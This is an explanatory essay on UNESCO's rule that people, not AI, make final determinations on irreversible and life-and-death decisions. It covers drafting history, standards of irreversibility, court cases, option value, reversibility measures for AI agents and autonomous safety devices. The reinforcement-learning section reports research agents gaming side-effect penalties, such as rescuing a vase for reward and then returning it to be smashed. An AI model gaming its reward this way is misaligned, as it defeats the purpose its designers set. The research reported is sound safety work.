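# Final human determination: reserving irreversible and life-and-death decisions to people when AI is used

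## The rule and the words it uses

Final human determination is the requirement that a person, not an AI system, settles a decision before it takes effect. The most widely agreed version is in the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the text on 23 November of that year. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed it as the first truly global framework on AI, backed by 193 member states.

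The rule, a single sentence in paragraph 26, is that "final human determination should apply" where people understand a decision to have an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where a situation "may involve life and death decisions". Its placement is slightly odd, because most of the paragraph is about whether to use AI at all, and requires the method to suit a legitimate aim, respect human rights and rest on rigorous science. The rule is followed by a call to keep AI out of social scoring and mass surveillance. The paragraph does not define "irreversible", "life and death decisions" or "determination".

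Paragraph 36 belongs to a separate principle, on human oversight. In it, the member states accepted that people will sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works better, and that they may cede control "in limited contexts". Humans must make that choice themselves, and they always keep ultimate responsibility. The paragraph's last sentence is that people should not, "as a rule", hand life and death decisions over to AI.

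Paragraphs 26 and 36 don't quite match. Paragraph 26 states no exceptions, while "as a rule" in the closing sentence of paragraph 36 leaves room for some. Paragraph 26 also covers irreversible decisions that put nobody's life at risk, which that sentence doesn't. A campaigner who wants the strict version can therefore cite paragraph 26, and a ministry that wants to automate a decision can cite paragraph 36. Paragraph 11 softens both by allowing that principles may conflict in practice and leaving states to resolve the conflict case by case, within the limits of human rights law.

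For less drastic decisions, the protections are weaker and do not require a human to decide first. Under paragraph 40, people affected by an AI application should receive a meaningful explanation unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. Under paragraph 38, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights or freedoms and put their case to a staff member with the power to correct it.

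Binding law, such as a statute or a treaty that a state has ratified, creates legal duties for those it covers. Soft law consists of agreed standards that governments urge one another or companies to follow, but that create no legal duty.

The Recommendation is soft law. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the drafters, explained that states do not ratify a UNESCO recommendation. UNESCO invites them to apply it and to report, generally every four years, on what they have done. The adopted text includes the words "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that Russia asked for these words and that several other states thought the point too obvious to need stating. Even so, Brazil's drafters copied the phrase about final human determination into an AI bill that would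 be binding if enacted.

### Where the person stands

Most arguments about the rule concern a person's role in relation to a machine's output, and the usual terms are easiest to learn from an example. A hospital alarm system might track a patient's breathing and also control the pump that delivers an opioid painkiller. Too much of the drug can stop the patient breathing.

- **Human in the loop.** The alarm sounds and the screen proposes stopping the pump, but nothing changes until a nurse presses a button. A person must approve each decision before it takes effect.
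- **Human on the loop.** The system stops the pump by itself. The nurse watches and can override it.
- **Human review.** The system stopped the pump at three in the morning, the patient complains of a night in pain, and a doctor goes through the log the next day. A person re-examines the decision afterwards, usually because someone contests it.
- **Ceding a decision.** The hospital lets the system's output take effect without a person deciding the case.

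The last term overlaps with the two before it. A nurse who is on the loop but busy in another room is not deciding anything, so the hospital has ceded the decision for those minutes. The hospital also ceded the decision during the night that the doctor later reads about in the log. Only the nurse with the button clearly satisfies a rule that a person must decide beforehand. Even that nurse may press it without looking, which is the worry behind the phrase "meaningful human control".

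Paragraphs 26 and 36 use none of the "loop" vocabulary, although it appeared in the drafters' working paper of April 2020, which collected principles from earlier documents. In a 2017 report, COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, said human beings should "always" be in the loop with robots. A survey of AI principles by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found that 69% of the documents surveyed had a theme of human control, under which important decisions stay open to human review. The working paper also quoted the 2019 principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which include safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination" and which the G20 had adopted. UNESCO probably took the noun "determination" from that phrase, but requiring a capacity for human determination is much weaker than requiring human determination every time.

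A COMEST principle requires human control at all times. In a short note beside it, UNESCO wrote that the experts should consider situations where "human control could be detrimental". The painkiller pump is a fair example. If the nurse is slow to arrive and press the button, the patient gets less air in the meantime.

### How the wording grew

In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts to write a draft. They finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by 15 May, and its principles contain no life-and-death rule. After a public consultation over the summer, they produced the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 September 2020. The rule first appears there, in a narrower form than the one states eventually adopted.

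| | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need final human determination | No such rule | Those in scenarios that "involve" life and death decisions | Irreversible or hard-to-reverse ones, and scenarios that "may involve" life and death decisions |
| How people come to hand over control | They "would have to share control" | They "would have to rely" on AI | They "would choose to rely" on AI |
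| Ceding life and death decisions | No sentence on it | No sentence on it | "As a rule", states and others should not |
| Link between reversibility and explanation | None | None | Meaningful explanation where effects are not temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk |

It isn't clear who put the life-and-death rule into the September draft. UN agencies commented that summer through a coordinating body, the UN High-Level Committee on Programmes. In *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), they asked the experts to explain the principle of proportionality more clearly, and the experts then placed the new rule under that principle. But the agencies did not request a rule about life and death, so at most their comments prompted the experts to rework the passage.

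States had until the end of 2020 to respond, and 48 did. Government experts then met online for a week in late April 2021 but got through very little of the text. The draft still limited final human determination to life-and-death decisions. By the end of their second meeting, on 25 June, paragraphs 26, 36 and 40 had their final wording (UNESCO, 2021). The rule was therefore extended to irreversible decisions during those two months, most likely in the consultations between the meetings, where 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on paragraphs 26 to 134 and worked through over 300 amendments.

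The report by UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, does not identify who proposed the changes to paragraphs 26 and 36. It does attribute many other positions to named countries, including Singapore's worry about sharing code and Russia's and Iran's doubts about protecting whistle-blowers. It also records no state objecting to the changes, although delegations could ask to have their reservations noted and often did. This is weak evidence that the wider rule met little resistance, because the delegates had agreed to withdraw amendments that found no support, and a dispute that ended in compromise might not appear in the report. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes intense negotiation over every detail of the document.

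The change from "would have to rely" to "would choose to rely" affects who can be blamed. Under the September wording, a hospital could say that it had no alternative because it had too few nurses and too many alarms. When someone chooses to rely on a machine, others can ask whether the choice was reasonable. That fits the rest of paragraph 36, where responsibility stays with humans even after they have ceded control.

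### The objection that the rule is too narrow

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that works on digital policy, followed the negotiations and criticised the rule twice. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (30 April 2021) called life and death "a very narrow set of circumstances". GPD wanted a final human determination to be required, or at least available, whenever an AI system's decision seriously affects someone's human rights, as in criminal sentencing. For less serious impacts, it accepted that a human decision might not always be feasible and asked for oversight and accountability instead.

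GPD published the second post on 3 August, after the text was final. It welcomed the new "as a rule" sentence as less restrictive than the earlier draft but thought it too weak, arguing that human determination and oversight are needed wherever AI decision-making may produce legal effects or have serious human rights implications.

By then states had met part of the complaint. The August post does not discuss the addition of irreversible decisions to paragraph 26, yet that addition arguably covers GPD's own example, since nobody can give a prisoner back the years already served. The remaining disagreement is about the right test. "Legal effects" is easier to apply, because a lawyer can usually tell whether a decision changes somebody's rights or duties, whereas people can argue for a long time about whether its consequences are reversible. But parking fines and routine tax assessments also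 have legal effects, and a rule that required an official's involvement in every one would divert a great deal of attention from other work to errors that a refund can fix. For such cases UNESCO's lighter remedy, which is to give reasons and provide a staff member who can correct the mistake, seems adequate if that person is actually available and has time. GPD's test is more persuasive for decisions in between, where a correction is formally possible but arrives after the person has lost a home or a job.

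### What the text leaves open

Even a government that fully intended to follow paragraph 26 would have to make several choices that the drafters did not make for it.

It would have to decide who the human is. In the hospital, that could be the nurse at the bedside, the doctor who prescribed the drug, the manager who bought the system, or the patient. Paragraph 35 asks states to ensure they can always trace responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", and it extends oversight beyond individuals to the public. This helps with liability after an accident, but it doesn't identify who should have decided, because a company can be liable for a decision that no particular person in it took. States excluded only the machine. There was strong consensus for a provision that AI systems should not have legal personality, though Japan asked the others not to rule out discussing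 it later.

The rule also leaves unclear when the human must decide. "Final" could mean the last step before a decision takes effect, or it could mean the last word, as when a court of appeal rules a year later. The first reading fits the rule much better, because a person who reviews an irreversible decision after it takes effect can no longer change the outcome. But an agency with a good appeals procedure could adopt the second reading and claim in good faith to be complying.

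The words "may involve" also leave the rule's reach unclear. The September draft covered scenarios that "involve" life and death decisions. Adding "may" brings in risks as well as certainties, with no threshold for how large the risk has to be. Stopping a painkiller pump clearly qualifies, but software that assigns the next free bed to a ward might also lead to someone's death, and so might a program that schedules lift repairs. The other half of the rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on how decisions "are understood" without specifying whose understanding counts. A developer might escape the rule by never having considered whether an action could be undone.

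The hardest gap concerns decisions that people make in advance. Suppose the hospital's medical board votes that the pump must stop whenever a patient's breathing falls below a fixed rate, and the system applies that order at night with nobody present. One could argue that humans made the determination, carefully and with more time than any nurse would have, and that the machine only carried it out, or equally that no human decided about this patient. Paragraph 36 partly supports the board because it lets people cede control in limited contexts, but its last sentence counts against the board when a life is at stake.

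If a general decision made beforehand satisfies the rule, almost any automated system complies, because somebody approved it and switched it on. If every case needs its own human decision, the rule forbids some equipment that is useful only because it acts before a person can. The phrase "as a rule" may be meant to allow such equipment, but neither paragraph contains a test for telling a justified exception from a merely convenient one.

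## What makes a decision irreversible

Taken strictly, the word "irreversible" in UNESCO's rule covers everything anyone does, because time runs in one direction. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Similarly, a couple who divorce will still have been married for those years, and a government that tears up a new highway can't recover the other uses the land could have had while the road was there.

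The word "irreversible" therefore needs a standard that specifies what must be restored and how much trouble is too much. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or also contains a value judgement. To say that milk stirred into coffee will not separate again is only to describe the world. But an official who calls a wrongly seized house "recoverable" is also judging how much expense and delay the owner should put up with.

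### Four standards

People who call a decision irreversible usually mean one of four things:

- Nobody can restore the prior state.
- Somebody could restore it, but only at excessive cost.
- Nothing can compensate for the loss.
- The decision closes off choices that people would otherwise have had later.

These often give different answers about the same event.

| | Can the prior state come back? | At what cost? | Can anything compensate? | Which later choices close? |
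|---|---|---|---|---|
| A death | No | No price is high enough | Not the person who died, though relatives may receive money | All of that person's |
| A deportation | Mostly: the person can return and regain legal status | Often high, in lawyers, travel and time | In part | Depends on whether an appeal can continue from abroad |
| A deleted database with a backup | Yes, if the backup is complete | Usually low | Usually | Few |
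| A wrongful arrest | The clean record can, the night in the cell can't | Low for the record | In part, through damages | Few, unless the person loses a job over it |
| A lost home | Sometimes | Low at first, then rising | Money buys a house, but not the same neighbours | Some, such as a school place or a job nearby |
| An extinct species | No | No known method at any price | No, for those who valued the species itself | Any future study or enjoyment of the living animal |

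Most people would accept that money and an apology can partly repair a wrongful arrest in a way they can't repair a death. If restoration were the only test, both would count as equally irreversible. The test would also cover trivial losses, such as the time lost to a late train, which makes it too wide to be useful.

Under the cost standard, irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein points out that people can often restore developed land, and even lost forests, so the question is how much it would cost. UNESCO's phrase "difficult to reverse" covers roughly the same idea. Reversal can also get harder over time. The day after a mistaken eviction, the landlord can hand back the keys, but a year later another family may live there, and reversing the decision would mean evicting them. A decision can therefore gradually become irreversible while an appeal is pending.

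Sunstein (2010) argues in *Irreversibility* that compensation can't replace some goods because they differ in kind from money. A payment can replace a lost delivery van but not a lost species of tiger, and people who object to losing the species don't think somebody owes them a sum equal to its value. The species still isn't infinitely valuable, since people regularly trade such goods against money and will pay only so much to protect them. *Irreversibility* also treats the concept as important in public health and medical practice.

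None of the four standards measures how bad a loss is. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. UNESCO's paragraph 26 sets no threshold of seriousness for irreversible impacts, so read literally, it would require final human determination even for a decision to remove a wisdom tooth. Any workable version must also require the loss to be large.

The deleted database is easy to restore only under certain conditions. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by how far anyone can undo them, and sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, whoever acted must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first requirement. If the agent had published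 the records instead of deleting them, a backup would not help, because readers would still know what they had read.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else keeps working after the agent's mistake, and found that undoing the mistake can destroy that person's work. Restoring a text file from a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit in every trial, even when the edit was in a different paragraph. A method that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits fell on the same line, it left the file alone for someone to sort out. In a database test, removing a table created by mistake also destroyed a row that someone had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

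### Irreparable harm in court

Judges face this problem when asked to stop an act before they have had time to decide whether it is lawful. An American court deciding whether to suspend an official order during an appeal weighs four things: whether the applicant is likely to win, whether they will suffer irreparable injury without a suspension, whether a suspension would substantially harm others, and where the public interest lies. An injury is irreparable, roughly, if winning the case later would not remedy it.

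Some appeal courts used to presume irreparable damage whenever an agency had failed to study a project's environmental effects. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1987 but, as Sunstein recounts, remarked that money can seldom make up for environmental injury, which is often permanent or at least long-lasting. The remark combines two standards, whether money can make up for the harm and whether the harm is permanent. A polluted lake might recover in thirty years and still be a loss that money can't make up for, or it might never recover and matter to nobody.

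Deportation shows how much reversibility depends on institutions. Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, asked the courts to postpone his deportation while they reviewed his case. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), the Supreme Court called deportation a serious burden but "not categorically irreparable". Until Congress changed the law in 1996, an appeal lapsed once the person left the country, so deportation ended the case for good. In the Court's view, the new law made deportation reversible, because people could continue their appeals from abroad and the government could help those who won to return and could restore their former status. The Court also held that a mere possibility of irreparable injury is not enough to justify suspending a deportation, which is a higher bar than "may involve" in UNESCO's clause on life and death.

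The Court had relied on an assurance in the government's brief that, by "policy and practice", it helped people return if they won after deportation. The National Immigrant Justice Center, a legal aid organisation, describes in *Nken v. Holder* a case in which the government issued the necessary papers only after volunteer lawyers had sent numerous emails and letters and then filed a motion with the court of appeals. Immigrant rights groups used freedom of information law to seek the records behind the assurance. According to the Wikipedia article *Nken v. Holder*, the government admitted to the Supreme Court in 2012 that its brief had been inaccurate and had made returns sound more reliable than they were. For three years, judges had official grounds for treating deportation as reversible, although the return process often failed.

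A decision can also become hard to reverse before anything physical has happened. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, considered a federal law that requires agencies to study environmental effects before they decide. For Breyer, the harm was that officials would make up their minds without the study. As Sunstein explains the argument, administrators are less willing to abandon a project that is nearly finished than one that has barely begun. If staff start acting on an AI system's recommendation before it reaches the person who is supposed to decide, that person faces the same pressure to go ahead.

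### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way to value the options that a decision closes off. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined an authority that must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, without yet knowing what each is worth. The authority can preserve the forest now and still allow logging later, but it can't undo the logging. As Sunstein summarises their argument, the authority should reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the options it would lose, and should be willing to pay something to wait for better information. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

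Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher later gave three conditions for it: the decider must be uncertain about costs and benefits, time must be likely to reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible.

Suppose an agency is considering an action it cannot undo. The action has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 120. The agency can act today, or it can spend 10 on a delay that reveals which outcome the action would have.

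- Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, because the agency then goes ahead only if the news is good.

An official who calculated only the value of acting now would get a positive number and approve the action, even though waiting is worth 38 more. Without the cost of the delay, waiting would be worth 60, which is 48 more than acting now, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 48. That 48 is the expected loss (40% of 120) that the agency avoids by waiting. The benefit of 100 doesn't affect the threshold, because the agency collects it either way, just later if it waits.

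If the agency could instead act, discover a bad outcome and repair it completely for 20, acting now would be worth 60 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, slightly more than waiting. The odds are the same, so acting now is better only because repair is possible. This is the best reason for a rule to single out irreversible decisions, since a pause before a reversible one often does more harm than the mistake it might prevent.

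The calculation also assumes that the decider learns something. If an official leaves a recommendation on the desk for a day and then approves it unread, the value falls to 12 − 10 = 2. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. One who stops half of the bad actions and lets all the good ones through brings the value to 60 − 24 − 10 = 26. If they also block a quarter of the good actions by mistake, the value drops to 45 − 24 − 10 = 11, which is less than the 12 from acting at once. Requiring a person to decide last therefore has option value only to the extent that the person knows, or can find out, something the system did not take into account.

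Keeping choices open can be harmful. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses and the Sirens, and describes constitutions as a way for societies to give up flexibility on purpose. A hospital board that decides in advance when a painkiller pump must stop also gives up flexibility, and patients may be safer as a result if tired staff make bad choices at night.

### Measuring the way back

AI researchers need a definition of irreversibility that a program can compute. Much of the work on this is in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers describe the agent's world as a set of states and its actions as moves between them. An action is irreversible if no later sequence of actions leads back to the state before it.

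Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action can achieve,

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ set to 1, R is just the best available chance of ever getting to y, which corresponds to asking whether anyone can restore the prior state at all. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90 and one a hundred steps away about 0.37, so a long way back counts as a partial loss. That version resembles the cost standard, with time as the only cost.

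The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where R measures how easily the agent can get back to a baseline state from its current one. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability. For every state in the world, the program checks how much harder the state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, counts any improvement as zero, and takes the average. In a deterministic toy world of ten states, with no discounting (γ = 1), the penalty is 0.2 for an action that cuts off two states and 0.8 for one that cuts off eight. Relative reachability is the nearest formal counterpart to closing off choices. The program subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, so the agent will still take an irreversible action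 if the reward for it is large enough.

They tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to move a box to get past, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. The agent took this route under the simple penalty, whatever the baseline, but almost always took the longer, safer route under relative reachability.

The baseline was harder to choose. If the program compares the present with the starting state, the agent tries to stop the rest of the world from changing. In a grid world with a sushi restaurant, an agent trained this way took a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a hungry customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. Comparing the present with a world in which the agent had never acted fixes this problem but creates another. One agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to be smashed,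 because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues got the best results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and following both branches forward to catch delayed effects. Even this method fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee.

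Another possible baseline is what would happen if a person made every decision. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. The paper presents this as a measure of performance, not irreversibility. But it suits a rule about final human determination better than a baseline of inaction does, because the realistic alternative to a machine's decision is usually a person's decision.

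Relative reachability requires a map of every state, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that is easier to compute, based on the order of events. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, under any course of action, of returning to the state before it. To estimate it, they take pairs of moments from the agent's history, shuffle each pair and train a neural network to predict which moment came first. If the network can predict the order with near certainty, as with a whole egg and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. They proved that the resulting reversibility score is never less than half the true chance of return under the agent's current behaviour. A very low score is therefore good evidence that the agent won't get back, but a high score is little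 evidence that it will. The agent's habits can also make a reversible change look irreversible. If the agent always happens to visit the kitchen before the hall, the network may wrongly classify the move from kitchen to hall as irreversible, so the agent has to vary its behaviour.

Later work has mostly tried to repair these estimates. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the order-of-events method for looking only a short, fixed time ahead and applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces that method with a running estimate and an explicit rollback step. *POLAR* (2026) also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and applies the idea to agents built on language models so that people can inspect an action's cost and side effects before it happens. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) identifies an error in planners that treat distance as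 the same in both directions. If a ledge is one step down but impossible to climb, such a planner still counts one step each way. The paper proves that this planner's penalty for an irreversible outcome is never more than three times the length of its own plan, however long the task goes on, so it may risk stepping off the ledge to avoid a detour.

All of these measures count states or steps, but people care much more about some states than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback. That seems necessary, but someone still has to make the value judgement that Manson asked about and decide that a life outweighs a thousand vases.

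### Refusals, small steps and repair bills

Inaction causes trouble outside grid worlds too. Sunstein warns that every option in a decision often carries irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks too. American appeal courts readily blocked damaging projects, but not when the block itself would do irreparable harm, for instance by keeping workers from removing diseased trees before an infection spread through national forests. The judge Richard Posner defended early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as buying an option, while other writers used the same theory to argue for delay, because nobody can recover the money spent on the cuts. Both arguments are valid in form, so choosing between them requires estimates of how large and how likely each loss is.

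A rule about irreversible decisions should therefore cover refusals. When software turns down an urgent housing application, nothing visibly happens, but the family may be sleeping in a car before anyone looks at the file again. A rule that requires a person to approve every grant but lets the system refuse applications by itself does more to protect the budget than the applicants.

Reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. No single tonne of carbon dioxide makes climate change permanent, but the gas accumulates, so concentrations can keep rising even while emissions fall. Similarly, a benefits office could refund any one small deduction, but a series of them can leave someone unable to pay the rent, and the person then loses the flat. Checking each action separately will miss this. Suppose a system is allowed to take any step that has at least a 95% chance of being undone.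 If it takes a hundred steps that each have a 99% chance, every step passes, but the probability of undoing all hundred is only about 37%, assuming the chances are independent. Somebody has to keep track of the combined risk and bring in a person when it gets too high.

People often learn whether they can reverse an action only when they try. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Although the command was the same each time, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box and Safari did not, and all three lost text from a richer editor. Assessments on paper were not much more consistent. One of the two, with AI assistance, reviewed 148 of their draft ratings of how reversible various software tools are. The reviewer agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than in the draft. The pair caution that this doesn't measure accuracy,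 because a single reviewer mostly approved ratings proposed by an AI. The result does suggest that first guesses tend to be optimistic, as the government's was in Nken's case.

Whoever calls a decision reversible should have to prove it. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an unrecognised action as irreversible by default, and in Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds the program treated one state as unreachable from another until the agent had found a path. A government office would have to test the appeal route or the backup before relying on it. The drawback is that people have to approve many harmless actions until somebody has done the tests.

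Finally, whether a decision is irreversible depends on who pays to undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible when nothing can compensate for it or the cost of doing so is prohibitive, but doesn't specify for whom. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is more exact and counts a change as reversible if the agent alone can undo it freely and at once, within time and cost limits set by contract. That works between two companies that negotiated the contract, but a person facing deportation or eviction hasn't negotiated any such limits. Readmitting a deported person costs a government very little, while that person may need a lawyer, a plane ticket and a new job. Sunstein makes a related point that the cost of precautions can fall mostly on those who can least afford it.

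It seems right, then, to measure the cost of repair from the position of the person who suffers the mistake. But the same eviction would count as reversible for a rich tenant and irreversible for a poor one, and an official can't check every tenant's savings in advance. The official could assume a tenant of modest means. Or the agency could promise to pay for the repair itself, so that more of its decisions would actually be reversible and fewer would need a person involved beforehand.

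### The European Union's answer

The European Union avoided most of these questions in its AI Act of 2024. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems, and sets out factors it must consider. One factor, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, is how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" given the available technical solutions. Under the same clause, an outcome that harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to correct or reverse.

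Under this test, harm to a person's health, safety or rights counts as irreversible regardless of backups, refunds or return flights. A death and a wrongful arrest clearly qualify, and deportations and lost homes very probably do too. The deleted database depends on its contents, because losing patients' records could endanger their health while losing a shop's sales figures would not. The extinct species qualifies automatically only if people's health or rights suffer too. Otherwise, the Commission would have to consider whether anyone can in fact bring the species back.

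Under this simple rule, wrongly refusing someone a benefit counts as no more reversible than a death if the refusal affects a fundamental right, even when an office corrects it within the hour. The factor will also rarely help to tell one candidate use from another. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so nearly every candidate will count as not easily reversible. The clause doesn't require a person to decide anything, since it only helps to determine which systems face the Act's stricter duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends many other parts of the Act but leaves Article 7 unchanged.

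## What counts as a life-and-death decision

Almost every public decision changes somebody's chance of dying. If a council starts salting its roads an hour later or a ministry raises a speed limit, some people will eventually die who would otherwise have lived. UNESCO's rule covers much of the software that governments use if all such decisions count as life-and-death, but hardly anything outside war if only executions and shootings do.

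The usual meaning lies in between. A decision is a life-and-death one if the survival of an identifiable person, or of some people in a group, depends on it. Stopping the painkiller pump in the hospital example clearly fits. But "depends" can mean anything from near certainty to a slight change in the odds, and people who want a sharper line have looked at quite different features of a decision.

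### Possible tests

The narrowest test is whether anyone intends a death. Executions and strikes aimed at a particular commander meet this test. But an ambulance dispatcher with one vehicle and two patients in cardiac arrest doesn't want either of them to die, so the test excludes the choice between them, which most people would call a life-and-death decision. The test is also of little use for judging decisions made by machines, because any intention belongs to the people who built or deployed them.

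Another test is whether the person at risk can be identified. Under this test, a surgeon's choice about the patient on the table is a life-and-death decision, but a limit on air pollution isn't, even if it saves two hundred people a year, because nobody will ever know who they were. The weakness of this test is that the result depends on when the decision is made. When engineers design a car's braking software, they can't know who will be hurt if it fails, but when the brakes do fail, the victim is a particular cyclist. Anyone who wanted to avoid the rule could make the decision before the victims could be identified.

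A test based on probability needs both a threshold and a unit of measurement, such as a single trip or a whole fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, a five-mile trip carries a risk of about one in a million, and nobody would call taking it a life-and-death decision. But half a million such trips a week would produce a serious crash roughly every two weeks. Whether the driving software counts as making life-and-death decisions therefore depends on whether the test is applied to each trip or to the whole fleet.

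A decision can also be judged by how close it is to the death. A minister who cuts a hospital's budget is far from any resulting death, because managers, doctors and nurses will all make their own choices before a patient dies. A nurse operating an infusion pump is very close. The time between decision and death can be a misleading measure of closeness. If a programmer writes an instruction three years before a device carries it out, and nobody can intervene in between, the instruction is about as close to the death as a decision to pull a trigger.

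The last test is whether the machine takes a life or saves one. It explains why people feel differently about a defibrillator and a gun, but many cases involve both. Software that sends the only lifeboat to one of two capsized dinghies saves the people from that dinghy and leaves the others in the water. A life-saving device can also kill by misfiring or by failing to act when it should.

The probability of death and its closeness to the decision seem the best guides to whether a decision is one of life and death. Intention, and whether the machine takes or saves life, matter more to whether the machine should be allowed to decide as an exception. UNESCO's phrase "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and several machines have been making life-and-death decisions for years.

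### Machines that already act alone

An implantable defibrillator is a small computer that a surgeon places under the skin, with a wire to the heart. It measures the time between beats. If the heart rate stays above a limit set by the cardiologist for a set number of beats, the device may first try to correct the rhythm with small pulses. It then gives a strong shock, when the patient may already be unconscious.

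To use a defibrillator in a railway station, a bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and the machine analyses the heart rhythm. On most models the bystander must then press a button to deliver the shock, while fully automatic models give a warning and deliver it themselves. Requiring a button press adds little human determination, because the bystander usually can't read a heart rhythm and has no reason to disagree with the machine. The bystander can block a shock by not pressing the button, but can't order one if the machine finds no rhythm that a shock would help.

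Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to estimate the time to a collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is one second from a stationary obstacle 14 metres ahead. Many drivers need about that long just to react. The system typically warns the driver and then brakes if the driver does nothing.

One example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a fighter pilot is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at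 five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it but doesn't have to do anything. In one training flight, a student passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had already begun the recovery when the student came round and pulled up harder.

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the count at 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts probably differ because the organisations last updated them at different times. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, and notes that a national commission on military aviation safety wanted more systems of this kind. The Navy is to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation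 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

The table shows how the tests apply to these devices and to driverless cars. It leaves out intention because nobody intends a death in any of the five cases.

| | Who is at risk? | How likely is death if the machine does nothing? | Can a person step in? | Takes life or saves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | One known patient | Very likely in a true emergency | Rarely in time | Saves |
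| Public defibrillator | One person, lying in front of the bystander | Nearly certain without other help | Yes, on most models | Saves |
| Emergency braking | Whoever is in or near the car | Depends on speed | The driver, barely | Mostly saves |
| Auto GCAS | The pilot, and any crew | Nearly certain | The pilot, if conscious | Saves |
| Driverless car | Unknown until a crash is about to happen | Doesn't apply, as the machine does all the driving | Rarely in time | Either |

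On probability and closeness, the first four plainly make life-and-death decisions, at least some of the time. Yet few people object to them.

Speed is one reason to let a machine act without a human decision. When a pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground, the aircraft will crash if it has to wait for a person to decide. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because a missile-defence battery also has only seconds to act, and its mistakes can kill people who were in no danger.

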